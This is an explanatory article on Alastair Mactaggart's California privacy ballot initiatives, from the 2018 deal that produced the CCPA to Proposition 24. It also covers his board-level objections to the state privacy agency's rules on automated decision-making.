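# Alastair Mactaggart's privacy campaigns and automated decision-making rules

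## How did a property developer's ballot initiative become California's privacy law?

Alastair Mactaggart is a San Francisco property developer who has twice used ballot initiatives to change California's rules on how businesses treat personal data. A ballot initiative is a proposed law that goes to a popular vote if enough registered voters sign a petition for it. His 2018 initiative led the state legislature to pass the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which lets residents see and delete the data businesses hold on them and stop its sale. His second, Proposition 24 of 2020, created the California Privacy Protection Agency, and he has sat on its board since October 2022.

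Mactaggart was new to politics. He had spent most of his adult life running a family real estate business with his uncle, and the engineers and entrepreneurs who filled his condominiums had made him rich, as Confessore (2018) wrote in *The Unlikely Activists Who Took On Silicon Valley — and Won*. By his own account, his concern about privacy began at a dinner, when he asked a friend who was an engineer at Google whether he should worry about what the company knew about him. He expected reassurance, but the friend replied that people would "flip out" if they knew. (The word is "terrified" in PBS's *Alastair Mactaggart on Data Privacy Laws* (2019) and "horrified" in CNN's *The unlikely activist behind the nation's toughest privacy law isn't done yet*.) He realized that he could ask the government for its records on him but could not ask a company. With Rick Arney, a friend who worked in finance,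 he turned this idea into a plan for a ballot initiative and founded Californians for Consumer Privacy to campaign for it.

### Why an initiative gives its sponsor bargaining power

California adopted the initiative process in the early twentieth century under Governor Hiram Johnson, who meant it as a way for voters to stand up to large corporations. A sponsor sends the text to the state attorney general for an official title and summary, then collects signatures. If enough are valid, the measure goes on the ballot, and a majority of the votes cast makes it law without approval from the legislature or the governor.

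A sponsor has leverage because an initiative statute is harder to amend than an ordinary one. Legislators can amend an ordinary statute by simple majority, but they can amend an initiative statute without voter approval only if its text allows it. Mactaggart's text required 70 percent of each house, according to Government Technology's *Major California Privacy Legislation and Ballot Measure Race Toward Looming Deadline*. An industry that expects to lose at the polls therefore has a reason to accept a bill instead, because it can lobby to change the bill the next year. A fairly recent rule also lets a sponsor withdraw a qualified measure from the ballot by a set date, which was June 28 in 2018. Until then, he can offer to withdraw it in exchange for a bill.

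### The campaign and the deal

Mactaggart told senators in *Testimony of Alastair Mactaggart* (2019) that he spent 18 months on research, starting in January 2016, and met dozens of lawyers, technical experts, businesses and privacy advocates. Mary Stone Ross, a lawyer who had worked for the CIA and the House Intelligence Committee, joined him in March 2016 and became the group's full-time president, according to Jezebel's *How a Woman Disappears From the History Books*. They filed a first version of the initiative in September 2017. Mactaggart filed a second in October because of comments they received from businesses and advocates through the state's Legislative Analyst. The technologist Ashkan Soltani, a paid consultant, helped with the technical details.

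The initiative covered large businesses and firms that traded heavily in data. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2017), such a business would have to tell a consumer on request what categories of data it collected about her and name every third party that received them. It would also have to stop selling her data if she asked, and it could not charge her more for making these requests. A consumer could sue over any violation, without proving harm, for $1,000 or her actual damages, whichever was greater, and a wilful violation could bring up to $3,000. A company that ignored the opt-outs of a million Californians would therefore have faced claims of at least a billion dollars.

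Mactaggart looked for other donors and found none. He told PBS that one billionaire liked the idea but feared that the technology companies could hurt his business. Mactaggart funded the campaign himself, spending more than $3 million, according to CNN. Between January and May 2018, its paid gatherers collected 629,000 signatures; the law required 366,000. Facebook, Google and Verizon each gave $200,000 to the committee against the measure, and Mactaggart also counted Amazon, Microsoft and Uber among his opponents. Industry watchers expected the fight to cost millions if the measure reached the November ballot.

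In May Senator Robert Hertzberg contacted Mactaggart's campaign manager and proposed that Mactaggart withdraw the initiative if the legislature passed a law he liked. Mactaggart thought the companies would never allow it, but he agreed on a text with Hertzberg, Assembly member Ed Chau and Senator Bill Dodd. On June 21 the text went into AB 375, until then a bill on broadband providers' privacy practices, according to a legal note on JD Supra. That left one week to pass it. The bill would take effect only if the initiative came off the ballot, as LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows. Mactaggart spent three days walking the halls of the Capitol to argue for it. On June 28 the Assembly passed AB 375 by 73 votes to 0 and the Senate by 36 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB375*, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it the same day.

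Ross was less willing to withdraw the initiative. She was an official proponent, so Mactaggart needed her signature, which she gave after a tense exchange of emails. She thought the bill was weaker than the initiative and expected lobbyists to weaken it further before it took effect in 2020. Mactaggart told Jezebel that he had been negotiating deals for 25 years and that the country's problem was that "no one wants to compromise."

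Mactaggart has attributed the unanimous vote to the public mood. IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, quoted him as saying that people "didn't want to be on the wrong side of this issue." The vote came a few months after the news that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of some 87 million Facebook users. But the public mood alone does not explain how quickly the law passed. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that welcomed the compromise, said the initiative had "provided the leverage" for it, and the timetable supports this.

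### What he gave up and what he gained

The table compares the initiative with the law as passed. Its sources are the Legislative Analyst's summary, IAPP's *California passes landmark privacy legislation* and *AB 1760* (2019), a staff analysis of a later bill from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

| | 2018 initiative | AB 375 |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered | Revenue of $50 million, or sale of data on 100,000 consumers or devices, or half of revenue from selling data | Revenue of $25 million, or data on 50,000 people, households or devices, or half of revenue from selling data |
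| Right to see data | Categories of data | Categories and the specific pieces, in a portable format if electronic |
| Who received the data | Each third party by name | Categories of third party |
| Right to delete | None | Data collected from the consumer, with exceptions |
| Children | No separate treatment from parents | No sale under age 16 without consent, from a parent if under 13 |
| Charging more to people who opt out | Forbidden | Allowed if the difference reflects the value of their data |
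| Lawsuits by individuals | Any violation, at least $1,000 | Data breaches only, $100 to $750 or actual damages if greater |
| Public enforcement | Attorney general and local prosecutors; whistleblowers if the attorney general declined | Attorney general, after 30 days to correct the violation |
| Amendment by legislators | 70 percent of each house | Simple majority |

His largest concession was on the private right of action, which lets an individual sue a business for breaking a law without waiting for a regulator. If a retailer kept selling a woman's data after she told it to stop, the initiative would have let her sue, but AB 375 left enforcement to the attorney general. Mactaggart told the Senate that the deal "lessened" the private right of action while keeping "substantial and meaningful penalties". This understated the change, because the deal removed the right for everything except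 data breaches.

In return he got rights that his own text had lacked, including deletion and the consent rule for children, and a law that reached smaller firms. He also got certainty, which he said he preferred to an election. Privacy advocates disagreed about whether the deal was fair. Consumers Union (2018), an early supporter of the initiative, backed the bill on condition that it be amended. At the press conference after the signing, Mactaggart thanked Nicole Ozer of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of California for helping to craft it. That night she issued a statement saying that the law "utterly fails" to give the public the privacy protections it had demanded. Her complaint had force on enforcement, because the law gave Californians far less power to assert their rights than the initiative would have, even though it gave them more rights.

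### Control over where data goes

Mactaggart explained the thinking behind the law to the Senate Commerce Committee in October 2018 and to the Judiciary Committee in March 2019. He grouped its provisions under transparency, control and accountability. Residents can find out what data a business has collected about them, get a copy and have it deleted. They can opt out of the sale of their data through a link that the business must put on its website. The business can't refuse to serve them for using these rights, and they can sue if it fails to protect their data from theft.

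He treated the opt-out as the most important of these and called it the "Right to Say No". He argued that people chose to deal with a particular shop or website, and most resented that records of those dealings ended up with hundreds of companies they had never heard of. The CCPA therefore allows a business to collect data on its own customers but lets them opt out of having it passed to other companies.

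He contrasted this with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which he described as requiring consent before any processing, though consent is only one of several legal grounds under the regulation. He said that most people click "I agree" without reading, and that Uber passengers have to share their location to get a ride, whatever the form says. He preferred a "set it and forget it" browser setting that would let users tell every site not to sell their data.

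He also made an argument about competition to the Judiciary Committee. By his figures, Google and Facebook took 63 percent of American digital advertising revenue in 2017, and he said part of their advantage came from trackers on other companies' websites. For example, Facebook can observe that a reader of the *New York Times* travel section seems about to book a trip to Europe, wait until she opens Instagram, and sell an airline the chance to reach her there. Facebook then gets the advertising money, and the newspaper that attracted her gets nothing. If she has opted out, Facebook may use what it learned only to advertise to her on the *Times* site, which would give publishers more bargaining power. He thought consent rules would instead favor large companies, since people readily agree to requests from brands they know and refuse start-ups.

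The argument has merit, but it depends on many people opting out. Consumer Reports objected that finding and refusing every company would be too much work for most people, according to staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The argument also doesn't address what Google learns from its own search engine, and it holds only if the law counts passing data to an advertising network as a "sale", a definition the industry soon tried to change.

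### The fights over amendments

Legislators began amending the CCPA within two months. SB 1121, Dodd's clean-up bill of August 2018, corrected drafting errors and stated explicitly that individuals could sue only over data breaches. Mactaggart told the Senate that technology companies had tried to use the bill to weaken key parts of the law and that his coalition had persuaded legislators to resist.

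In 2019 privacy groups tried to win back what Mactaggart had traded away. AB 1760, by Assembly member Buffy Wicks, would have required businesses to get consent before sharing anyone's data and to collect only what a service needed. The ACLU of California, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse co-sponsored it. Advertisers opposed it partly with an argument Mactaggart had also made, that consent requests numb people and favour companies they already know. Staff of the committee Chau chaired objected that the ink on the CCPA "has not yet dried". EFF's *Update on A.B. 1760* reported that the committee stopped the bill in April. Californians for Consumer Privacy is not listed among the registered supporters or opponents. SB 561, written by Senator Hannah-Beth Jackson and sponsored by the attorney general, would have let individuals sue over every right in the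 CCPA. It died in the Senate Appropriations Committee, according to Media Alliance's *Privacy Groups Preserve CA Consumer Privacy Act*.

Industry-backed bills sought to narrow the law. SB 753, by Senator Henry Stern, bore directly on the competition argument. It would have let a business share device and cookie identifiers to serve a specific advertisement without the transfer counting as a sale, according to a second JD Supra note. Some industry associations backed the bill, the law firm Alston & Bird noted, but it came off the agenda before its April hearing, IAPP's *Competing CCPA amendments sculpt law's scope* reports.

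As in 2018, Mactaggart was readier to settle than the groups on his side over AB 873, a bill by Assembly member Jacqui Irwin. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce sponsored the bill, which would have narrowed the definition of personal information by dropping data merely "capable of being associated with" a person. Irwin argued that, without the change, a shop might have to search its security footage for a customer who asked for her data. In a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 873* (2019), his group, Californians for Consumer Privacy, opposed the change and called the definition "a cornerstone of the CCPA", but offered to accept the word "reasonably" before "capable". By July the group was neutral, Irwin told the Senate Judiciary Committee. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, still called the bill an erosion of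 the law, and Jackson, who chaired the committee, said it would turn "a weak cup of tea" into water. The bill failed on a 3–3 vote, as reported in Courthouse News' *Efforts to Gut Consumer Privacy Act Largely Fail*. The word "reasonably" was later added to the statute anyway.

Two other contested bills ran out of support:

- **AB 1416**, by Assembly member Ken Cooley, would have let businesses sell data for government programmes or fraud detection even after a consumer had opted out. It passed the Assembly 47–17, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1416*, but Cooley cancelled its Senate hearing in July.
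- **AB 846**, by Assembly member Autumn Burke, began as a California Retailers Association bill to protect loyalty schemes. Senate amendments then limited the sale of loyalty data to third parties, industry turned against it, and it stalled.

Five milder bills passed. The most important, Chau's AB 25, exempted employees' data from much of the law for a year but required employers to disclose what they collected. AB 1564 let online-only businesses take requests by email instead of telephone. AB 874 dealt with public records, AB 1146 with vehicle warranties and recalls, and AB 1355 with drafting errors.

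Ross's prediction did not come true, at least in 2019. Mactaggart told PBS that he had spent all that year keeping the law intact, and that it had come through with "basically no bad amendments". The privacy groups agreed about the result in Consumer Reports' *Privacy groups praise CA legislators for upholding privacy law against industry pressure*, though they thanked Jackson and Wicks by name and did not mention Mactaggart.

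### Why he filed again

Despite the win, Mactaggart announced a new initiative for the 2020 ballot on September 24, 2019. In an open letter quoted in AdExchanger's *The Privacy Advocate That Brought You The CCPA*, he wrote that lobbyists had "explicitly prioritized weakening the CCPA", and he expected them to return every year. He told CNN that he might not have pursued another initiative if businesses had not spent nine months "trying to gut this thing". To prevent lobbyists from weakening the law, the initiative would still let legislators amend it by simple majority, but only in ways that served its purpose of protecting consumers.

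He also said that the attorney general was set up as "a cop, not a regulator", and that a complicated industry needed a body with expert staff to write guidance. He wanted stricter limits on the use of sensitive data such as health or precise location, and he hoped that a stronger California law would raise the standard for any that Congress passed. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Drafter of CCPA Ballot Initiative Filing New Privacy Proposal* (2019), he also announced transparency requirements for automated decision-making and for profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict things about a person. He did not ask for the broad private right of action that he had given up in 2018.

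## What did Proposition 24 change, and how did he answer its critics?

Mactaggart drafted the new initiative with Robert Hertzberg, the senator who had proposed the 2018 deal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California is trying to rewrite the rules of online privacy* (2020). More than 930,000 people signed the petition, according to Californians for Consumer Privacy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and the initiative went on the November 2020 ballot as Proposition 24. Mactaggart and his wife, Celine, were its only major funders. Dunne reported in Digital Privacy News that Mactaggart had given nearly $5.9 million by late October, while opponents had raised about $158,000.

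Technology companies had paid for the fight against Mactaggart in 2018 but spent nothing against Proposition 24. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Internet Association, whose members included Facebook, Google and Amazon, testified against the measure that summer but took no formal position once it reached the ballot, according to CalMatters (2020). Mactaggart said in Media Alliance's *California Voters Get Say on Data Privacy Law* (2020) that companies could not "spend money against privacy" while facing antitrust cases. Mary Stone Ross, who had worked with him on the first initiative and now led the campaign against the second, took the companies' silence as a sign that they had gotten what they wanted in private talks with him. Her theory does not easily explain why the advertising trade groups opposed the measure, though they gave no money either.

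Privacy and consumer groups split over Proposition 24. Consumer Watchdog, Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and the California NAACP supported it, as did several unions and the Los Angeles Times editorial *Yes on Prop. 24* (2020). The ACLU of California, the Consumer Federation of California, Public Citizen and the racial justice group Color of Change opposed it, along with the California Nurses Association and the state Republican Party. The Markup noted that EFF and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) took no position. Voters approved the measure with 56.23 percent in favor, according to Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Law and Agency Initiative (2020)*.

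### New rights and a limit on amendments

The CCPA let residents stop a business from selling their data but gave them little say over how the business used it. Proposition 24, *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020* (2020), also lets them limit the use of "sensitive" data. This includes genetic data, private messages, precise location, and data on health, race, religion, union membership and sexual orientation. After such a request, a business may use the data only for what an average customer would expect from the service and for a few other purposes, such as security. A taxi app could still use a passenger's location to send her a car, but not to work out which clinics she visits. Residents can also have a business correct wrong information about them.

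Proposition 24 extended the right to opt out of the sale of personal data to cover "sharing" as well. The Los Angeles Times reported that Mactaggart had concluded that the CCPA left advertising networks largely untouched. Companies could claim that they were sharing data, not selling it, or sign contracts that made the network a "service provider". Proposition 24 defines sharing as passing data to another company for advertising based on a person's activity across different businesses and websites, even if no money is exchanged. It also bars service providers from this kind of advertising. Mactaggart's argument about competition had depended on closing this gap. The definition does not cover first-party advertising, in which a business advertises to its own customers using data it collected from them.

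Businesses may now collect and keep only the data that is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to their stated purposes. The measure tripled fines for violations involving children. The law had covered businesses that handled data on 50,000 people, households or devices, but the measure narrowed this to businesses that handle data on 100,000 people or households. Most of the changes took effect in January 2023.

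To guard against more bills like those of 2019, the measure lets legislators amend the law by simple majority only if the amendment is consistent with and furthers the purposes listed at the start of the measure. His campaign called this a "one-way ratchet", and Consumer Reports gave it as a reason to vote yes.

Opponents thought it would also block better laws. A critique published by Santa Clara Law argued that the measure made it "functionally impossible" for privacy law to evolve. An opinion piece in the San Diego Union-Tribune warned that any future privacy law that conflicted with the measure would be void. Both overstated the problem, because a law conflicts with the measure only if it fails to further the measure's purposes, and a stricter privacy law normally would further them. But those purposes also include "giving attention to the impact on business and innovation", so a company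 could use that clause to challenge a stricter law in court. The ratchet therefore works as Mactaggart described for most bills, but judges ultimately decide whether a bill furthers the measure's purposes.

### A regulator with its own budget

Before Proposition 24, the attorney general both wrote the CCPA's regulations and enforced them. Mactaggart wanted more expert guidance and thought the attorney general's office was too small to police the internet. His campaign promised an agency with twice as many staff as the state then had enforcing privacy law, and one place where residents could complain. EPIC's *California's Proposition 24* was lukewarm about other parts of the measure but called a dedicated agency "a major step forward".

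A five-member board governs the California Privacy Protection Agency. The governor appoints the chair and one other member, and the attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. Members should have expertise in privacy, technology and consumer rights. They can serve for up to eight consecutive years, but whoever appointed them can remove them at any time, which limits their independence.

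The agency's funding is more secure than its members' seats. Proposition 24 provides $5 million for the first year and $10 million for each year after, adjusted for the cost of living, so the agency doesn't need legislators to approve its basic budget every year.

The agency can write rules, audit businesses, demand records and, after a hearing, impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if the violation is intentional or involves a child. If a company ignored the opt-outs of 10,000 adults and each counted as one violation, it could owe $25 million. The agency may give a company time to correct a violation first, but it no longer has to. The attorney general can still sue, and can make the agency pause a case while doing so.

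*The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020* also required the agency to write rules on 22 subjects, including risk assessments and automated decisions. In a risk assessment, a business whose use of data poses a significant risk to privacy must weigh that risk against the benefits and regularly submit the result to the agency.

### The clause on automated decisions

The clause, a single sentence, requires the agency to write rules on "access and opt-out rights" for businesses' "use of automated decisionmaking technology, including profiling". When a consumer asks for access, the business must give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely outcome for her.

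The measure defines profiling as the automated processing of personal information to evaluate a person, particularly to analyze or predict things such as work performance, health, finances or movements. It does not define automated decision-making technology (ADMT). The term could cover only software that rejects loan applications by itself, or also a credit score that a loan officer reads before deciding. The clause creates no opt-out right itself and does not specify which decisions people can opt out of, so both matters depend on the rules.

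The clause is modelled on Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling", if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when people have given explicit consent, but they can still contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

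At a board meeting on April 4, 2025, Mactaggart said that the drafters took the language on automated decisions "directly from GDPR" but left out the word "solely" because they "didn't want that huge loophole in the law" (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025). If the law covered only fully automated decisions, a bank could have an employee click "confirm" on every rejection its software produced and then argue that a person had decided. By the time of the meeting, he regretted the omission.

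The wording supports his account. The definition of profiling matches the GDPR's almost word for word, and the phrase about "the logic involved" also comes from the GDPR. But besides "solely", the drafters also dropped Article 22's restriction to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Without either limit, the clause could cover anything from refusing a mortgage to choosing which shoes an online shop shows first, so the agency had to decide which decisions its rules would cover.

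The campaign, Californians for Consumer Privacy, described the clause to voters in broad terms, asking them to imagine an algorithm that showed them only jobs that matched its estimate of their qualifications. The campaign said the measure would let them find out about such profiles and stop automated processing based on them, but nobody had yet written the rules for this. The official arguments for and against the measure in the state's voter guide did not mention automated decisions, apart from a remark by the president of the California NAACP about "online racial profiling".

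### Paying for privacy

Ross told CalMatters that Proposition 24 "undermines and weakens the rights that we have today". Mactaggart said he was "gobsmacked" that she opposed a measure he considered so much better than existing law. EFF was less hostile, calling it "a mixed bag of partial steps backwards and forwards".

Critics most often complained that businesses could charge people more for keeping their data private. Jacob Snow, an ACLU attorney, said this would push poor people to give up their privacy to save money. In *Big Tech quiet in California data privacy initiative fight* (Woolfolk, 2020), Richard Holober, president of the Consumer Federation of California, compared it to express lanes for the wealthy. EFF objected in particular to a new exemption for loyalty clubs.

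Mactaggart replied, "They call it 'pay for privacy,' I call it 'preserve the free press.'" His campaign argued that a newspaper that lives on advertising could go bankrupt if readers could refuse to have their data sold and still read it for free. He also pointed out that the CCPA already allowed charges for people who refused, and Californians for Consumer Privacy's *Fact vs. Fiction* claimed that Proposition 24 made "no changes of any substance" to that part of the law.

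He was mostly right about the text. The CCPA already allowed price differences that reflected the value of a person's data, and the loyalty clause covers only programs "consistent with" the rest of the law, so that limit still applies. But the measure changed one provision to require that the price difference be "reasonably" rather than "directly" related to the value of the data. It also let businesses pay people for permission to share their data as well as to sell it. His reply left out that his own 2018 initiative would have banned such price differences.

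### Opting out or opting in

The ACLU and EFF wanted businesses to get consent before collecting or using anyone's data. EFF argued that most people never change the default settings on their devices, so a right to opt out protects few of them. Ross said the system put the burden on consumers and made it "very hard to opt out".

Mactaggart gave the Los Angeles Times two answers. The first was that in 2011 the Supreme Court had struck down a Vermont law that required consent, on First Amendment grounds. That law restricted the sale of doctors' prescription records for drug marketing, so it is unclear how far the ruling applies to a general consent rule. His own side didn't treat the ruling as an obstacle. The California Secretary of State's *Argument in Favor of Proposition 24*, which Celine Mactaggart signed, told voters that legislators could later strengthen the law with "opt-in for use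 of data". The measure also kept the consent rule for selling children's data and extended it to sharing.

His second answer was the "set it and forget it" signal that he had described to the Senate. Opponents said that companies could ignore the signal if they posted a "Do Not Sell" link instead. Both sides had some support in the text, because one subsection lets a business choose between the link and the signal, while another requires it to obey an opt-out made on a consumer's behalf, including by a signal, "regardless of whether" it chose the link. If the second subsection governs, his answer is good, because a single setting removes most of the burden that Ross complained about, although it does nothing for people who never change their settings.

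### Lawsuits by individuals

EFF's Adam Schwartz said that without effective enforcement "you just have a piece of paper", and that no agency would have the resources to pursue every company that broke the law. Both he and the ACLU wanted a private right of action.

Mactaggart didn't dispute the value of lawsuits, which his first initiative had allowed. He said he felt bound by his 2018 compromise with legislators: "Whether I'm misguided or naive or whatever, I figure we had a deal." This explains his choice but doesn't answer Schwartz's point about resources. The text supports the objection, since individuals can still sue only over data breaches, though these now include the theft of an email address and its password.

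He added that district and city attorneys could enforce the law alongside the agency, and his campaign said that all 58 counties and the four largest cities could do so. The measure doesn't provide for this. Its section on civil penalties mentions only the attorney general, so local prosecutors would have to rely on another statute.

### Exemptions for business

Opponents also argued in the voter guide that Mactaggart wrote the measure "behind closed doors" with input from technology companies and rejected almost every suggestion from 11 privacy and consumer groups. "Why would I do that?" he asked Woolfolk. "On what planet does that make sense?" Some of the exemptions the opponents listed were real, and others were smaller than they claimed.

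In the guide's argument against the measure, critics warned that companies could collect the data stored on Californians' phones when they left the state, and they were right. The campaign replied that California can't regulate commerce in other states, and that data generated in California remained "wholly protected". The measure's text contradicts the second claim. The CCPA did not "permit" a business to store data on a device in California and collect it once the device and its owner had left. *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020* changed "permit" to "prohibit", which reversed the provision's meaning.

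In the same argument, critics said employers could go on "secretly" gathering data about their workers for years. The measure did extend the exemption for employers from January 2021 to January 2023, which delayed workers' right to see their data. But employers still had to tell workers what kinds of data they collected. The campaign stressed the measure's new ban on retaliation against workers who use their privacy rights, which the text does contain.

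The ACLU of Southern California objected to what it called "a carveout written by the credit-reporting industry". The new exemption is narrow. It covers the names, titles and contact details of people who own or run businesses, when agencies that report on businesses' credit use them for limited purposes.

EFF found that Proposition 24 offered weaker protection for faces, fingerprints and DNA, because it covers such data only if a business uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone. A business could collect face scans for another purpose and later decide to identify people with them. The campaign falsely told critics of facial recognition that Proposition 24 prohibited it. The measure lets people limit how a business uses their faceprints, but the business can use them until the person objects, and can still use them afterwards for services that customers would expect to need them.

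### A long text and an early vote

The Santa Clara critique also argued that it was too soon to rewrite the CCPA, which had been in force for less than a year. Mactaggart thought waiting was riskier, because industry had almost unlimited money for lobbying. "If you don't do anything, they will win eventually," he said, as quoted by Ballotpedia. The 2019 legislative session gave him some grounds for this fear, although the CCPA came through it largely intact.

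Opponents also complained that the measure ran to 52 pages of fine print. The campaign answered that other propositions on the ballot were "just as long", but the three it cited had 35, 21 and 18 pages. Elsewhere in the same document, it gave the better answer that an initiative amending a law has to reprint the parts it leaves unchanged. That accounts for much of the length, but it also makes the changes harder to find. A voter would have had to spot one altered word to learn that the rule on travel had been reversed.

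## What did he object to in the rules on automated decisions?

Attorney General Rob Bonta appointed Mactaggart to the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency in October 2022. The agency had not yet written the rules on automated decisions that Proposition 24 required, so he could now vote on how to interpret his own clause.

Two other members, Lydia de la Torre and Vinhcent Le, helped produce the first drafts. These required a business using ADMT to notify people beforehand, let them opt out, explain on request how the technology worked in their case, and carry out a risk assessment. The duties applied when a business used ADMT to make any "significant decision" about a person, such as one on a job, a loan or housing. They also covered "extensive profiling", which meant systematically observing workers, students or people in public places, or profiling people for behavioral advertising.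 Training ADMT on personal data brought similar duties, and training some other AI systems required a risk assessment.

### From opponent to supporter

On December 8, 2023, the board approved including behavioral advertising in the draft rules. Mactaggart later apologized for having supported this, saying he had confused it with "cross-context" behavioral advertising, which relies on data from other companies' websites and which Proposition 24 already let people refuse. The draft also covered a business's advertising to its own customers.

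He voted against the drafts on March 8, 2024, when the board moved them toward formal rulemaking by 3 votes to 2. On November 8 he cast the only vote against starting the formal process. Staff and some colleagues had assured him that the board could fix the text after the public commented. Jeffrey Worthe, a member who had voted to go ahead, said he had wanted the public to see the drafts.

The public sent more than 1,600 pages of comments. At the board's April 4, 2025 meeting, Mactaggart said they showed that "the situation is worse than I thought it was", according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's transcript. He set out most of his case that day, and the board agreed to narrow the drafts. It released a revised text for comment on May 1 and adopted the rules 5–0 on July 24, with Mactaggart voting in favor.

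### A privacy law or an AI law?

Mactaggart's broadest objection was that the agency was trying to "regulate AI through the back door of privacy". He said the drafts would control the use of AI on people more strictly than any bill the legislature had passed the year before. Legislators were considering dozens of AI bills, and a task force the governor had set up had just issued guidelines. "This is a privacy statute, not an AI regulation statute," he told the board. He warned that overreach would help those who wanted a federal law to override California's.

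He made the same complaint about employment. Unions and workers had written to the agency about surveillance and unfair schedules. He accepted that these were real problems but thought employment law should address them.

Worthe went further and proposed dropping ADMT from the rules, since few people had been thinking about AI when they voted in 2020. Mactaggart said he would support that. The chair, Jennifer Urban, answered that the statute required rules on the subject, so leaving them out would create its own legal risk.

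Urban also disputed Mactaggart's idea of privacy. She said that when a business uses personal information to make decisions that violate civil rights, "that is very much a ...", and that courts had said so. She mentioned gig workers whose platforms had dropped them without notice and who couldn't find out what information the decision was based on.

The text of Proposition 24 supports Urban on this point, because its definition of profiling includes performance at work. Mactaggart could reasonably argue that the agency should use this power sparingly, but his own measure extended the law to employment.

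### Where the data goes

His objection came from a view of privacy he had held since 2018, that people mainly need control over who gets their data. "It's not the fact that it got processed," he said. A map app has to process the destination of a user driving to a reproductive health clinic, and she expects it to. She is harmed if the company sells that information or an abusive partner obtains it. He made the same distinction about a laptop that unlocks when it recognizes its owner's face. He thought the manufacturer should have to assess the risk if it sells the faceprint, but not merely because the feature exists.

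He thought automation could protect privacy, because no employee would need to look at a person's file. He also complained that the drafts treated the use of a particular technology as risky in itself, whereas the statute's test is whether the processing poses a significant risk.

Some of his own examples undercut this argument. He said it would be "super creepy" for an employer to work out which woman was about to get pregnant and fire her first. He also objected to shops using face recognition to pick out valuable customers, and called it egregious to reject an applicant because of a "wrong-sounding name". The data doesn't have to leave the business in any of these cases. He was asking for limits on harmful uses as well as on transfers, so his position was closer to Urban's than his general statements suggested.

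The argument was stronger against the rules on training. The draft covered training any ADMT "capable of" certain uses, whether or not the business intended them. Worthe compared this to ticketing someone for owning a fast car. Mactaggart added that companies often train a system while people are using it, and gave the example of a pacemaker that sends data back to its manufacturer to improve the device. Staff replied that if the device fell within the listed purposes, a patient could refuse to let her data be used for training. The board first agreed to cover only uses that a business planned, permitted or had already begun. Staff then took training out of the ADMT rules but kept it as a reason to require a risk assessment.

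### Advertising to one's own customers

Mactaggart had designed Proposition 24 to let businesses keep advertising to their own customers. He believed the 2011 Supreme Court ruling on Vermont's prescription records required this. But the draft rules would have let customers opt out of such advertising if it relied on profiles of their behavior, a right consumer groups wanted. In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Audio Transcription of Recorded Public Comment Session* (2024), the head of the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body, compared the proposal to telling a shopkeeper not to make recommendations.

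In April Mactaggart said the drafts would also stop contextual advertising, which depends on what a person is reading or doing at that moment. Urban and the agency's lawyers corrected him, since the definition of behavioral advertising excluded contextual advertising. He replied that the rules could still cover advertisements through their definition of a significant decision. The draft defined this as one that resulted in "access to" certain goods and services, including healthcare, housing and "essential goods or services", or in their provision or denial. Software chooses which advertisements people see, so he asked whether a man who never saw a hospital's advertisement, or a coupon for groceries, had lost an opportunity that his neighbor got.

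Urban told Mactaggart he was "simply misapprehending the way this works mechanistically". But Kristen Anderson, an agency lawyer, acknowledged that "access to" seemed to be his main concern and that the board could delete it. The board deleted it and asked for wording to clarify that an advertisement was not a significant decision. It also dropped behavioral advertising from the rules. Urban was right about contextual advertising under the behavioral advertising provision, but the definition of a significant decision was vague enough to justify Mactaggart's worry.

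Mactaggart also claimed that the statute permits first-party advertising. Another agency lawyer, Lisa Kim, pointed out that the law can allow an activity and still require a business to assess its risks. Mactaggart answered that he saw no significant risk when a company he had chosen to deal with showed him an advertisement. This was a better argument against requiring an assessment, and it left the board to decide a question of policy.

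### The threat of lawsuits

Mactaggart told the board that if it passed the drafts, "we'll be sued repeatedly and by many parties". He listed six objections from the public comments:

- The rules on cybersecurity audits, which formed part of the same package, went beyond the statute by prescribing how to do an audit.
- The risk assessments compelled businesses to speak, contrary to the First Amendment.
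- The agency had invented the term "behavioral advertising".
- The drafts would destroy first-party advertising.
- The notices before use were also compelled speech.
- The statute's mention of ADMT was so brief that rules this extensive amounted to an unconstitutional delegation of power.

He asked for a report on these risks and a pause in the rulemaking until staff had finished it. The agency's general counsel, Philip Laird, said it was frustrating to hear the claim that nobody had done the work, because his team had given the board confidential legal advice several times. Mactaggart acknowledged the memos but thought staff had dealt with problems one by one without reconsidering the general approach.

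Mactaggart had first wanted a public report. Drew Liebert, another board member, feared that publishing it would give opponents a blueprint for litigation, and Urban refused to support the motion unless the advice stayed privileged. Mactaggart agreed to receive the advice in private. Laird then promised legal advice on the revised text, and the board dropped the motion without a vote.

Mactaggart also wanted the agency to save its money for enforcing the right to stop the sale of data, which mattered more to him than testing the limits of its powers. He cited a group that had tried to send 128 privacy requests to one carmaker but could not submit any because the company's online forms never opened.

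The narrower text addressed his points about advertising, but it still required risk assessments and notices before use. The compelled-speech argument he had found credible in April could therefore still be made against the rules he voted for in July.

### What would the rules cost?

Mactaggart said the agency's own estimate was $3.5 billion in costs and 98,000 lost jobs in California, along with $31 billion in lost investment. He thought even this was too low, because it left out businesses outside California.

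The figures covered the early years of the whole package, so they are a poor guide to the cost of the ADMT rules alone. Urban said cybersecurity audits accounted for most of the cost, mainly because the statute required them every year. The agency's economists put the first-year cost of risk assessments at $207 million, about 6 percent of the total Mactaggart cited. He replied to Urban that the statute let the agency take a business's size into account, and that a small firm's annual audit might be expensive without doing much for privacy.

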